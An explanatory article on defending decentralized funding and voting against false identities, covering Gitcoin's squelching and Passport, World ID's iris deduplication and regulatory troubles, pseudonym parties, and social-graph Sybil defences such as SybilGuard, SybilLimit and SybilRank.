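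The number of false donors grew with the matching funds. Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding in Grants Round 10 and Beyond* reports a marked rise in Sybil attacks in the ninth round. Gitcoin defended itself by giving more weight to donors who verified their identity beforehand and by looking for false accounts among those who had donated. It "squelched" the accounts it judged to be false, leaving their donations out of the matching calculation.

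Three kinds of evidence led to squelching: people's reviews of sample accounts, fixed rules that picked out suspicious patterns such as very many donations to one project, and a machine-learning model's scores for the accounts that nobody had reviewed. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) found that the model's most useful clues in the eleventh round were clusters of accounts at one internet address and the date a donor joined GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

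Gitcoin also used the reviewers' verdicts to estimate the total number of false accounts, which it could compare with the number it had squelched. The table combines the squelching figures in Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* with the estimates in its *GR14 Governance Brief*.

| Round | Donors squelched | Estimated share of false donors (95 per cent interval) | Share of donated money from squelched accounts |
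|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (September 2021) | 5.1% | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | no figure |
| 12 (December 2021) | 29.7% | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 22.1% |
| 13 (March 2022) | 12.4% | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 4.7% |
| 14 (June 2022) | 35.9% | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 19.4% |
| 15 (September 2022) | 23.1% | no estimate | 17.2% |

Gitcoin squelched too few accounts in one round and too many in the next. In the thirteenth round it squelched 2,071 accounts but estimated that 2,453 were false, so by that estimate it missed at least 382. In the fourteenth it squelched 16,073 but estimated that only 9,916 were false. Even if the true number was at the top of the estimate's interval, 11,247, more than 4,800 honest donors lost their influence on the matching. Gitcoin traced the excess partly to a budget cut that saved between $10,000 and $15,000. It paid for 3,000 human reviews, down from 12,000 in the previous round, so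 the model learned more from the fixed rules and less from people.

These estimates depend on the reviewers' judgement, and Gitcoin had no independent way to check whether the accounts they judged false really were. The estimates also depend on the method of calculation. For the twelfth round, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) put the share of false donors at 16.4 or 26.3 per cent, depending on how it treated accounts that people had already squelched. By the lower estimate, Gitcoin squelched far too many accounts, while by the higher one it squelched about the right number. The share of donations that came from the removed accounts is also uncertain. The report puts it at 12 per cent, while Gitcoin's later table gives 22 per cent.

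Gitcoin used the term "fraud tax" for the matching money that false accounts would have diverted. To estimate it, Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10*, removed the suspect donors and recalculated the results. The fraud tax came to less than $6,000 in the eleventh round, $879,000 in the fourteenth and $285,000 in the fifteenth. However, if thousands of the donors excluded in the fourteenth round were honest, some of the $879,000 should have gone to the projects they supported.

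Many of the people behind the accounts wanted free tokens rather than the matching fund. New blockchain projects sometimes give tokens to their early supporters, which is called an airdrop. Some donors gave small sums from many accounts in the hope of receiving several shares, a practice called airdrop farming. Some projects paid influencers to hint that an airdrop was likely. Gitcoin decided that people could donate in the hope of an airdrop, but not give to the same project from several accounts. Honest projects lost matching money whatever the farmers' motives were.

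Others wanted the fund itself. In the fifteenth round, Gitcoin found a ring of 33 projects that stood to receive $250,000 in matching money. When it recalculated the round without the squelched accounts, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000, which suggested that a few dishonest projects had been taking money from many others. Gitcoin limits how much each project can receive, but an attacker can get around this by entering several projects, much as he gets around the square root by using several accounts.

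### Passport and the price of a false identity

Squelching happens after an attacker has donated, but Gitcoin also tried to deter attackers beforehand by making false accounts too expensive to be worth creating. Donors could raise the weight of their donations in the matching from 50 per cent to as much as 150 per cent by linking a Google or GitHub account, or by joining a scheme for proving that they were real people. In 2022 Gitcoin introduced Passport, in which users collect "stamps", each recording that they have passed one such check. This kind of scoring is based on the cost of forgery, so a stamp that would cost more to fake should count for more.

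The first version of Passport's score followed the principle only loosely. It measured how many stamps a user had and how unusual her combination of them was, on the assumption that both took effort. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* describes the results from September 2022, when 20,055 people used Passport. Nearly all had a stamp for a Twitter account, but fewer than half had posted more than ten times. All had a GitHub account, but fewer than a tenth had five or more projects on it. Some of these people may have been new or inactive, but dealers sell basic accounts like these in bulk.

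In that round, 58 per cent of the accounts Gitcoin squelched had a Passport, while about half of all donors used one, so Passports were, if anything, slightly more common among squelched accounts. Higher trust bonuses also didn't go with steadily fewer squelched accounts, though Gitcoin would have expected this if stamps were a good defence on their own. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Gitcoin made some errors in squelching accounts, and a rule that donors couldn't lose their bonus during the round may have distorted the scores. But 87 per cent of Passport users had earned a bonus of more than 100 per cent, so the checks were easy to pass.

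A stamp that an attacker can buy has the same effect as a higher fee in Bennett and colleagues' theorem. Suppose tokens cost $1 each, a convincing Passport costs $20, and fees bring the cost of each voting account to $21 before it holds any tokens. With $10,000, the attacker can still run 238 accounts and cast about 1,091 quadratic votes, compared with 100 from a single account. Bennett and colleagues conclude that proof of personhood falls outside their theorem only if obtaining further credentials costs more than the attacker expects to gain.

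In quadratic funding, a fixed price per Passport discourages small attacks more than large ones. If each Passport costs $20, an attacker who gives $1 from each account breaks even at 21 accounts and gains $7,900 with 100, before any scaling. *New Online Communities* (2023) raises a related objection, that Passport resists false accounts only to the extent that it requires evidence of group membership.

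Raising the standard also keeps out honest people. Gitcoin observed that newcomers look much like cheap false accounts, and sophisticated attackers look much like experienced users. Three or more accounts sharing an internet address was one of the better signs of an airdrop farmer rather than a newcomer, but a strict rule based on it could also exclude three honest donors in a shared house. Donors who had staked Gitcoin's token (locked it up as a sign of commitment) were rarely suspicious, but Gitcoin expected attackers to start staking once they knew it helped.

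The *GR14 Governance Brief* used a hypothetical example to argue for letting people in first and looking for false accounts afterwards. Suppose 100 accounts want to take part and 20 are false. If only 20 complete every identity check and another 20 complete some of them, the other 60 have no say, and a small group holds most of the power in a system meant to spread it widely. If instead everyone takes part and the detection team removes 15 accounts, two of them wrongly, 85 remain, including seven false ones.

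Quadratic funding gives coordinated accounts more weight than their number suggests. If the seven false accounts each give $1 to the same project, it can claim $42 in matching funds. If seven honest people each give $1 to a different project, and those projects have no other donors, the projects get no matching funds. Detection also needs constant work. By the fifteenth round Gitcoin had replaced its machine-learning model with a set of separate scores, and one commenter on the fraud report advised it to assume that every detection method has a "half-life".

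### From stamps to wallet histories

By its twentieth numbered round, in 2024, Gitcoin had stopped asking most donors to collect stamps. Passport now used a model to assess a wallet's past transactions on Ethereum, and Gitcoin combined this with a matching rule that discounts donors who give to the same projects. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reported that the organizers relied on these two measures alone for a round with 35,109 donors and a matching fund of $1.647 million. Donors with a Passport score of 0 attracted no matching money. Gitcoin told one donor that a donation counted for half at a score of 1, and that its weight rose steadily to full at 25.

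This saved honest donors some trouble and stopped attackers from qualifying with a batch of cheap social media accounts. An attacker could still prepare wallets in advance by giving each one a history, while honest people who are new to Ethereum have little or none to show. Gitcoin's *Passport’s Model Based Detection* forecast that the two measures together would make the distribution of matching funds 20 per cent more effective for the round.

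In October 2025 another donation platform, Giveth, ran two quadratic rounds for Gitcoin. The rounds distributed $300,000 to 64 projects, with 1,286 donors taking part, according to Luz's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*. Donors needed a score above 50 from Passport's model or above 15 from stamps, and donations of $1 or less earned no match. Giveth's staff then searched by hand and found some false accounts that had passed these tests. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that removing them would have made no practical difference to the results, so the organizers left them in.

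Those rounds had far fewer donors than the 44,736 of the fourteenth round, but they were also much narrower, so the drop can't be attributed to stricter checks. The checks could still matter a lot to a single project. A co-founder of Recon complained that his project ranked fifth by donations and thirteenth by number of donors but only 28th by matching money. Giveth replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for matching, and that four of the nine came from people who had given to no other project. The matching rule heavily discounts such donations. Nobody established how many of the donors who didn't qualify were false and how many were real people.

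By then Gitcoin was moving away from quadratic funding. Its April 2025 round had been the first to use another method alongside quadratic funding, paying projects for work they had already done (Gitcoin, 2026). Later that year it closed Grants Lab, its main business unit. Gitcoin gave a commercial reason for the change, saying it believed it could have earned large returns by investing in successful projects instead of only giving them money (Gitcoin, 2025). It had $17 million and two full-time staff left.

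Gitcoin's plan for 2026 still included a 25th round, funded mostly by other organizations. But *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) describes the first quarter as preparation for "the sunset of Gitcoin Grants" and for a new funding programme named after d/acc, Buterin's term for speeding up technologies that protect people. In October 2026, members of Gitcoin's forum were discussing a proposal to use the idle treasury, and in November they were discussing whether Gitcoin's governance should use a graph of who trusts whom.

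## One body, one credential: iris scans and meetings in person

Proof of personhood is the attempt to give each living human exactly one credential. An attacker could buy more accounts to collect Gitcoin's stamps, but he has only one pair of eyes and can't be in two places at once. Two proof-of-personhood methods depend on these limits. World ID scans irises and rejects anyone who has already enrolled. In pseudonym parties, proposed by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, participants all gather at the same hour and each leaves with one token.

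World ID comes from World, a company Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded as Worldcoin. By April 2026, close to 18 million people in about 160 countries had enrolled, according to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*.

### From an eye to a credential

To enrol, a person downloads World's app and finds an Orb, a scanning device about the size of a football. The Orb photographs her face and eyes (World, 2025), and the system must then establish that she is a live human and has not enrolled before.

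The first check happens in the Orb, the device that scans the iris. Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia* describes cameras that work from several angles and in several bands of light, both to get a sharp image and to catch fakes. A secure chip signs each result so the network can verify that it came from a genuine Orb.

For the second check, software turns the picture of the iris into an iris code by measuring the texture at many points and recording each measurement as ones and zeros. To compare two codes, it calculates the share of bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Codes from different eyes differ in roughly half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye differ in fewer bits but rarely match exactly, because the light changes or an eyelid covers part of the iris. The software therefore counts two codes as the same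 eye if their distance is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.32, two codes of 10,000 bits that differ in 2,500 places (0.25) count as the same eye, and two that differ in 4,600 places (0.46) count as different eyes.

The network has to compare a newcomer's code with every earlier one. World originally did this on a central server. Now, according to World's privacy page, it divides each code into "secret shares" that look random on their own, and independent computers compare the shares without having access to the code. For example, to hide the bits 1011, you could generate four random bits, say 0110, and give them to one computer. You would then give a second computer 1101, which has a one wherever the first two strings differ. Either computer's string reveals nothing on its own, but combining the two recovers 1011. By exchanging more random-looking values, such computers can also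 calculate the distance between two codes without reassembling either. World's scheme is more elaborate, but it uses the same idea.

World says it therefore never stores biometric data. But the network has to keep the shares somewhere to recognize people who return. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, argued that any system of this kind needs a searchable database of everyone's biometrics "somehow, somewhere". Splitting the codes makes that database much harder to steal, since a thief would have to break into several computers, but enough operators working together could still rebuild it.

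### Voting once without giving a name

Suppose a DAO wanted to give each World ID holder one vote. In World's original design, the user's phone held a secret key, and the matching public key went on a public list of enrolled people. To vote, the user sent a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The proof showed that she held the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, so the DAO learned that she was enrolled but not which key was hers.

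On its own, this would let her vote as often as she liked. To prevent that, her phone also sends a nullifier, which World's technical documentation describes as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the organization asking for the proof, and the action. If she votes twice on proposal 12, the same three inputs produce the same nullifier, and the DAO rejects the second vote. On proposal 13 the nullifier is different, so the DAO can't connect her votes on the two proposals. The nullifier only limits each account to one vote per proposal, so the system still depends on the iris comparison to limit each person to one account.

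On 17 April 2026 World announced a redesign of World ID. Previously, an ID was tied to the device used to enrol, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Under that design, someone who lost her key couldn't enrol again, because the network accepts each person only once and would recognize her iris, and a thief could keep using a stolen key. Under the new design, Coinlive reports, a World ID is an entry in a public registry to which the holder can attach several keys. She can replace or cancel a key and name a recovery agent to help if she loses them all.

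If the nullifier depended on a voter's key, which can be replaced, she could vote, change her key and vote again. It has to depend on something that stays the same, such as her account. But if anyone could calculate nullifiers from account numbers, a DAO could try all 18 million accounts and find out who had cast each vote. To prevent this, World has a group of servers help produce each nullifier using a secret that no single server holds.

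Ethereum IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum project, describes the general method. The phone converts the account, organization and action into a point P on an elliptic curve. It multiplies P by a random number r and sends the result, rP, to the servers. They multiply this by their secret number k and return krP. The phone then removes r, which leaves kP, the basis of the nullifier. This keeps P hidden from the servers and k hidden from the phone. Each server has only a share of k, and the phone needs responses from a minimum number of servers. The servers also have to limit queries, because someone who could query every account would be able to match accounts to votes. The operators could do the same if enough of them pooled their shares.

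The redesign also adds new ways to lose control of an account. A recovery agent who can restore access to an account may also be able to take it over. Because holders can add their own devices, they can probably add a stranger's phone too, which would make a World ID easier to sell.

World's founders have said they hope to "enable global democratic processes", a phrase that Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* quotes sceptically. So far, most of the demand has come from business. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the company announced integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and VanEck in April 2026, though it had struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. In October, Zoom began to show a blue badge beside verified people on calls, and several financial firms planned to keep Orbs in their offices. None of these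 uses is a governance vote. World claims that people have used World ID more than 450 million times, about 25 times per enrolled person, but a login or a video-call badge is a much weaker test of the system than a vote over a treasury, where an attacker might gain millions.

### Why deduplication is harder than unlocking a phone

A phone compares a face or finger with its owner's. If a stranger has a one in 100,000 chance of passing, the owner has little to worry about. World ID compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake.

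Let p be the probability that two different people's codes match by accident, and N the number of people already enrolled. The newcomer avoids a false match with one of them with probability 1 − p, and with all of them, if the comparisons are independent, with probability (1 − p)^N. The network therefore wrongly refuses her with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the false match rate p is one in a billion and the database size N is 18 million, a newcomer has about a 1.8 per cent chance of being wrongly refused. Earlier applicants would have had a lower risk because they were compared with fewer people. Adding up everyone's risk gives about pN²/2, or 162,000 people wrongly refused by the time the database reached 18 million. At the phone's error rate of one in 100,000, a newcomer would match about 180 strangers, and the network would refuse almost everyone.

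Ford uses this multiplication to argue against biometric identity. He calculates that with a false-match rate of one in 100,000, a single iris scan of a newcomer to India's Aadhaar, an identity system with more than a billion people, would produce 10,000 false matches. Aadhaar therefore has to combine two irises and ten fingerprints. But *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a University of Cambridge page about John Daugman's iris-recognition methods, calls it a common error to multiply a fixed rate by the size of the database. The operator of a large iris database can lower the match threshold, and each reduction of 0.01 cuts the false-match rate almost tenfold. The table applies the formula above to the rates on that page.

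| Threshold (Hamming distance) | Odds of a false match per comparison | Newcomers wrongly refused with 18 million enrolled | With 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 99% | almost all |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 50% | almost all |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 9% | 99.6% |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.2% | 49% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.1% | 7% |

Such low rates have some support from real data. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), Daugman compared every possible pair among 632,500 images from a border-control programme in the Middle East. With reasonable thresholds, the false-match rate was below one in 200 billion. Ford is right that a database of a billion people can't use the same match threshold as a phone, but his calculation doesn't show that irises are unsuitable for a database that large.

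However, a stricter threshold makes the software fail more often to recognize an eye it has already scanned, because two codes have to be closer to count as a match. On a phone, the owner then has to try again, but in deduplication the failure lets someone enrol twice.

In 2018, NIST, the United States' standards institute, independently tested iris software for both kinds of error. With the software set so that one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match, two of the best programs failed to find 1 in 123 and 1 in 120 of the people who were in it. At the second rate, if all 18 million World ID holders tried once to enrol again, 150,000 would succeed. A single attacker might keep trying, and if his attempts were independent, he would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 84 tries. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because an eye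 that the software recognizes easily once will usually be easy to recognize the next time. But he could try to spoil the picture deliberately, and the Orb would have to reject poor images to stop him.

NIST's test did not cover the Orb. *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* gives World's own figures for its open-source iris software, tested on public collections of images. World compares its error curves with those of entrants in a 2005 contest and concludes that its software is at least as good as the commercial programs of that time. It also reports that its software misses fewer true matches than other open-source programs. These results are reasonable evidence that the software works, but they don't establish how often the network, with millions of codes from Orbs in shops and shopping centres, mistakenly refuses a newcomer or lets someone in twice.

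### Trusting the maker of the Orb

The iris comparison can only find duplicates. A made-up iris code with random bits would match nobody, so it would pass the uniqueness test more reliably than a real person's. The Orb's check for a live human and its chip's signature keep made-up codes out. Anyone who could get a chip to sign false codes could create as many voters as they liked.

Ford doubts that any hardware could withstand a determined attacker who has the device. He thinks biometric systems may be good enough against casual fraud but not against corrupt officials, organized criminals or spy agencies. Aadhaar raised an alarm only when several of a newcomer's biometrics matched an existing record, so a fraudster could register fake prints and irises together with one of his real thumbprints. He could later log in with the thumbprint, and if anyone noticed the match, he could blame chance.

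In July 2023, on the day of World ID's public launch, Buterin published an assessment that sorted the risks into privacy, accessibility, centralization and security. He observed that a database of iris codes lets anyone who scans a person's eyes find out whether she has enrolled. On centralization, he worried that outsiders cannot verify that an Orb has no back door, so a dishonest manufacturer could create unlimited fake identities even if the software is perfect. He suggested having several manufacturers, random audits of devices, and a way to cancel the credentials that a dishonest manufacturer had issued. He thought that every form of proof of personhood had serious flaws, and he favoured combining them, with biometrics more useful at first and social vouching in the longer run.

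World's usual answer is that outsiders can check its work. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) quotes its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, telling Fortune that "Everything is open source and auditable." He compared public unease about the Orb to people's early distrust of fingerprint readers on phones. Experts can check the published code for design mistakes, but they can't tell from it what is running inside a particular Orb. World's whitepaper, in the copy kept by WorldDAO, describes two outside audits, of its smart contracts and its cryptography. One auditor, Nethermind, found that World had fixed 92.6 per cent of the problems it had reported. Those audits matter for the secrecy and counting of votes, but they don't cover the step in which a person gets a credential.

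### Orders from regulators and courts

World gave many people tokens of its own currency for enrolling, and several authorities objected. Kenya's government suspended enrolment on 2 August 2023, citing concerns about security and personal data. At the time, crowds in Nairobi were queuing for tokens worth about $50. On 5 May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World had used the tokens to induce consent and had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. It gave the company seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority banned payment for scans because Brazilian law requires consent to be freely given, and money could sway people in need. World said it complied with the law and appealed, but lost.

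Payments also threaten the integrity of a vote. They attract people who want the money and have no use for the credential, and those people have little reason to refuse when someone else offers to buy it.

Spain's data protection agency ordered World on 6 March 2024 to stop collecting data for up to three months. The agency had received complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw their consent. World accused the agency of going around European law, under which the lead authority for the company was in Bavaria, and of spreading inaccurate claims about its technology. A Spanish court left the order in force. The Bavarian authority finished its own investigation in December 2024 and required World to introduce a deletion procedure that met European standards. World appealed and asked the courts to decide whether data it had split among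 several parties counted as anonymous.

Letting people delete their iris codes conflicts with limiting each person to one account. Suppose a woman enrols, votes, asks World to delete her iris code and enrols again. Her new account has a new nullifier, so she can vote a second time on the same proposal. Cancelling her old account would not help, because the DAO can't tell which vote came from it. World could prevent the second vote by delaying each deletion until current votes had ended, but after that it would have to enrol her again as a new person.

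On 22 May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning people there, after it had scanned 8,302. The commissioner found the collection of face and iris images excessive, partly because the staff beside the Orb could see that the applicant was human. But the staff couldn't see whether the applicant had already enrolled at another Orb, which is mainly what the iris scan is for. The commissioner also objected that World kept images for up to ten years to train its software.

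On 4 May 2025 Indonesia's communications ministry suspended World's registration because one of its local companies had not registered and the service was using another company's certificate. World paused its scans and said it would clarify the requirements. In late 2025 authorities in the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand also ordered it to stop, and Thailand told it to delete the data of about 1.2 million people.

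Each such order excludes people from a global vote who would have been willing to enrol. Others can't enrol because they have no smartphone, live far from an Orb or have lost their eyes, and some refuse on principle. A DAO that accepted only World IDs would get no votes from any of these people. If it also accepted other credentials, someone with both kinds could vote twice.

### Pseudonym parties

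Ford's alternative, which he first proposed with Jacob Strauss in 2008, needs no biometrics or names. It resembles Douceur's requirement that a network test all its participants at the same time, but the scarce resource is a human body instead of a computer. People gather in an enclosed space before a fixed deadline, when the organizers close the entrances. The attendees leave one at a time, and an organizer scans one code from each person's phone. The code becomes that person's token, valid until the next gathering, which might be a week or a year later.

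After the party, the organizers publish the list of tokens, which are random numbers. Anyone who was there can compare the length of the list with the size of the crowd. At a gathering of thirty people, everyone can count the crowd themselves. At a larger one, the organizers display a running total, and attendees film the exits to make sure that nobody goes back in. Attendees can wear masks. When a token holder votes online, cryptography converts her token into a tag that works like World's nullifier, so a second vote can be detected without identifying the voter.

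This open count is the main advantage pseudonym parties have over the Orb. Nobody outside World can check that its 18 million credentials belong to 18 million people, but a visitor to a pseudonym party can see whether there are about 300 people in the hall.

If parties are held in more than one location, they must all close their doors at the same moment, or a person could attend one and drive to another. Noon in one place is three in the morning in another, so Ford suggests changing the hour with each round of parties. He also considers dividing the world into three federations of about eight time zones, each with its own closing time, and accepts that a few determined people near the borders would collect two tokens.

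Distance also makes fraud by organizers easier. A corrupt group could invent a party that never happened and support it with fabricated video. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from one location to attend and report on the party at another. The organizers of a false event would have to bribe or frighten every stranger who might be a witness. If ten come and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a bribe, the organizers have about an 11 per cent chance of silencing them all. The method is better at exposing an invented party than a slightly inflated headcount, since few witnesses could tell a crowd of 1,000 from one of 950.

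A token is easy to sell, and Ford tries to deal with this too. Each attendee hands in her recording devices and enters a curtained booth, where a machine prints one real token and several false ones. Only she knows that the first is real. She can sell a false one to a vote buyer, who can't tell the difference, and keep the real one. The buyer must not know how many tokens the machine printed, or he could demand them all. If someone is watching her so closely that she couldn't use the real token later, she can assign her vote to a trusted representative in the booth. Ford describes the machine as a work in progress.

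The larger difficulty is scale. If each scan takes five seconds, ten lines can clear a crowd of 10,000 in about 83 minutes. If everyone also spends a minute in a booth, fifty booths will take more than three hours. To match World's enrolment, organizers would have to hold 1,800 parties of that size at the same hour, with guards, barriers and witnesses at each, and repeat them whenever the tokens expired. World can scan people one at a time over several years and needs to enrol each person only once.

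Ford compares the alternatives against four goals: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He grants that biometrics could give each person an equal vote, but he doubts that they are inclusive or secure and says they fail on privacy. He rates only pseudonym parties as satisfying all four goals. He acknowledges that his analysis is informal and partly subjective, and he is judging his own proposal by goals he chose.

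Ford's rating for inclusion seems generous. Anyone who misses a party, perhaps because of bad weather or a night shift, has no vote until the next one. For people on duty, he suggests absentee participation with location tracking during the event, to which they would agree in order to prove that they are not at a party somewhere else. Somebody too ill to leave home would also need the tracking, and would lose the privacy that the party offers everyone else. Prisoners and people under constant surveillance would probably have no safe way to take part.

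## Vouching and social graphs: inferring real people from who knows them

Iris scans and pseudonym parties require people to show up in person, while social methods use the relationships people already have. An attacker can create a thousand accounts in an afternoon and link them to one another however he likes, but he can link one to an honest person only if that person accepts the link. If such links are scarce, a map of who knows whom, called a social graph, may reveal which accounts are probably false.

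### Attack edges and random walks

Suppose a choir has ten members, and each knows six of the others. A man who wants to control its votes invents ten more singers and links them to each other in the same pattern. He then persuades two real members to accept one invented singer each. The graph now has two clusters, with 30 links inside each and two between them. Those two are attack edges, links between an honest user and a false identity. If he invents another thousand singers, there are still two attack edges.

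Cutting two links would separate all the invented singers from the real ones. The real singers are much harder to separate from each other. Splitting them into two groups of five would mean cutting at least ten links, because each person knows at most four others in their own group and so at least two in the other.

A random walk uses this difference. It starts at a real member, follows one of her links at random, then one of that person's links, and so on. Two of the ten real members each have one attack edge among their seven links, so the first step from a randomly chosen member has a 2/10 × 1/7 chance, or about 3 per cent, of crossing one. Within five steps, roughly one walk in seven has crossed.

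In a large graph with few attack edges, walks can be much longer and still stay among honest people. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) shows that with n honest users and g attack edges, a walk of w steps from a random honest user has at most a gw/n chance of crossing an attack edge. For a million honest users, 50 attack edges and 2,000 steps, that limit is 10 per cent.

### How many false identities each link lets in

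SybilGuard lets each user decide whom to accept without a central operator. Each user randomly chooses, in advance, an outgoing link for routes that arrive on each of her links. Two routes that reach her along the same link therefore leave along the same link and stay together from then on. In the simplest version, each user sends out one route of w steps and registers her public key with everyone on it. She accepts a stranger if their routes cross and the person at the crossing has the stranger's key on record.

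Honest users' routes usually cross because long routes through a well-connected graph behave somewhat like lists of names drawn at random. Two such lists of 2,000 names from a million people have a 98 per cent chance of sharing at least one name. But routes from false accounts can reach the honest cluster only through an attack edge, and all routes that cross the same edge then follow the same path. They differ only in how many steps they have left. The records along the path hold one key for each possible number of remaining steps, so an attack edge can admit at most w false identities.

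Yu, Gibbons and colleagues improved on this in *SybilLimit* by replacing the long routes with many short ones, which are less likely to cross an attack edge. They compared the two methods in theory and in a simulated network of a million honest users.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per attack edge, in theory | order of √n log n | order of log n |
| The same, in the simulated network | about 2,000 | about 10 |
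| Attack edges at which the guarantee ends | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false identities to outnumber honest users | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

"SybilLimit: A Near-Optimal Social Network Defense against Sybil Attacks" proves that any defense based only on a social graph must accept at least some fixed number of false identities per attack edge, meaning a link between an honest user and a false identity. SybilLimit is therefore within a factor of log n of the best possible result, where n is the number of honest users. Even the best method gives an attacker some votes for each person fooled, and those votes could decide a close contest unless the voting rule tolerates a share of false voters.

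Both guarantees hold only if the honest part of the graph is "fast mixing", which means that a fairly short random walk is about as likely as a very long one to end at almost any given point in it. A graph divided into cliques with few links between them is not fast mixing. Attack edges must also be rare, so SybilGuard counts only links between people who trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives. Each linked pair exchanges a secret key outside the system, perhaps by phone, and each user links to no more than about 30 friends.

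To test the mixing assumption, Yu and colleagues examined data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. But users could easily befriend strangers on Friendster and LiveJournal, so creating attack edges there probably took little effort. Attack edges would be harder to create in a graph limited to close friends and relatives, but that graph might split into families and workplaces and mix more slowly.

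### SybilRank and the Tuenti trial

A company that runs a social network can see the whole graph, so it can use a simpler method. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, introduces SybilRank, which ranks accounts by how suspicious they are. The operator gives "trust" to some accounts it has checked, called seeds. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. If this continued indefinitely, each account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends. SybilRank stops after a few dozen rounds at most, when trust has spread through the honest cluster but little has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and the accounts with the lowest results are the most suspicious.

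Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, on a snapshot of 11.3 million accounts from August 2011. Tuenti employed 14 people to inspect accounts reported by users, and only about 5 per cent of those were false. All of the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were false. The researchers then inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000 in the ranking. All 100 from the lowest block were false, as were about 90 per cent of those sampled across the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to about 10 per cent.

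By checking the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, Tuenti's inspectors could find about 180,000 false accounts in an estimated 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours if they relied on user reports. The other 20,000 or so accounts belonged to real people. Even in a block of 50,000 where a sample of 100 turned up no real accounts, about 3 per cent, or 1,500 people, could still be real. These errors did little harm at Tuenti, where staff looked at an account before closing it, but a DAO that removed voters by rank alone would have disenfranchised all the real people among them. Tuenti kept the total number of false accounts confidential, so readers can't calculate from the published results what share SybilRank missed.

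### False accounts with real friends

Cao and colleagues attribute the sudden drop above the lowest 200,000 to false accounts that had befriended many real users. Such accounts seem to have been the norm on Renren, a Chinese social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied false accounts there, and Cao and colleagues report from an earlier version that 70 per cent of those detected had no links to other false accounts. These accounts formed no cluster, so a method that looks for clusters of false accounts would miss them.

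Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, which linked every false account at least to its inviter. They found dense groups of false accounts there. The Renren sample may also have been unusual. The detector used to find its false accounts relied partly on how often an account sent friend requests, so it would have been good at catching accounts that tried to befriend strangers. Still, comparing the two networks suggests that attackers build clusters only where a site's rules encourage it.

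SybilRank did much worse in a second trial at Tuenti, in February 2014. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) found in *Íntegro* that only 43 per cent of the 20,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were false. Some of the false accounts higher up the list had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254. But Tuenti was already using SybilRank by then and may have removed the false accounts that the system found most easily.

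Íntegro, Boshmaf and colleagues' method, predicts which honest users are likely to accept friend requests from strangers, using simple facts such as how many friends they have, and gives those users' links less weight. An attacker can't easily interfere with the prediction, because it depends on the behaviour of people he doesn't control. In the same trial, 95 per cent of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake.

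Íntegro was useful because attack edges on such sites were easy to get. In a sample of 8,888 real Facebook users who had received a friend request from a false account posing as a stranger, 32.4 per cent had accepted. Boshmaf and colleagues also cite sellers who would connect a false account to 1,000 users for $26 or less. At $26 per 1,000, the 100,000 attack edges needed to overwhelm SybilLimit in a simulation of a million users would cost $2,600. SybilLimit was designed for links between people who trust each other, which nobody sells so cheaply, but the calculation shows what could happen if a DAO used ordinary online friendships instead.

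Ford argues that attackers can avoid building the cluster that these methods look for. Many people might each create two or three extra identities and link each one to a different set of honest acquaintances. This takes more effort per identity, but the graph then has no small set of links separating the fake identities from the real ones.

### Honest people who look like a false cluster

SybilGuard and its successors are closely related to community detection, the search for densely linked groups in a graph. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues set out the connection in *The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks* (2013), and others had already proposed using ordinary community-detection programs to find false accounts. Such a method finds the community around the trusted user and treats accounts outside it as suspicious.

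Suppose the second ten singers in the choir are real. They moved to the town last year, know each other well, and have two links to the older members. The graph is the same as when one man invented them all, so no method that uses only the graph can tell the two cases apart. The newcomers would lose their votes because they have few friends among existing voters.

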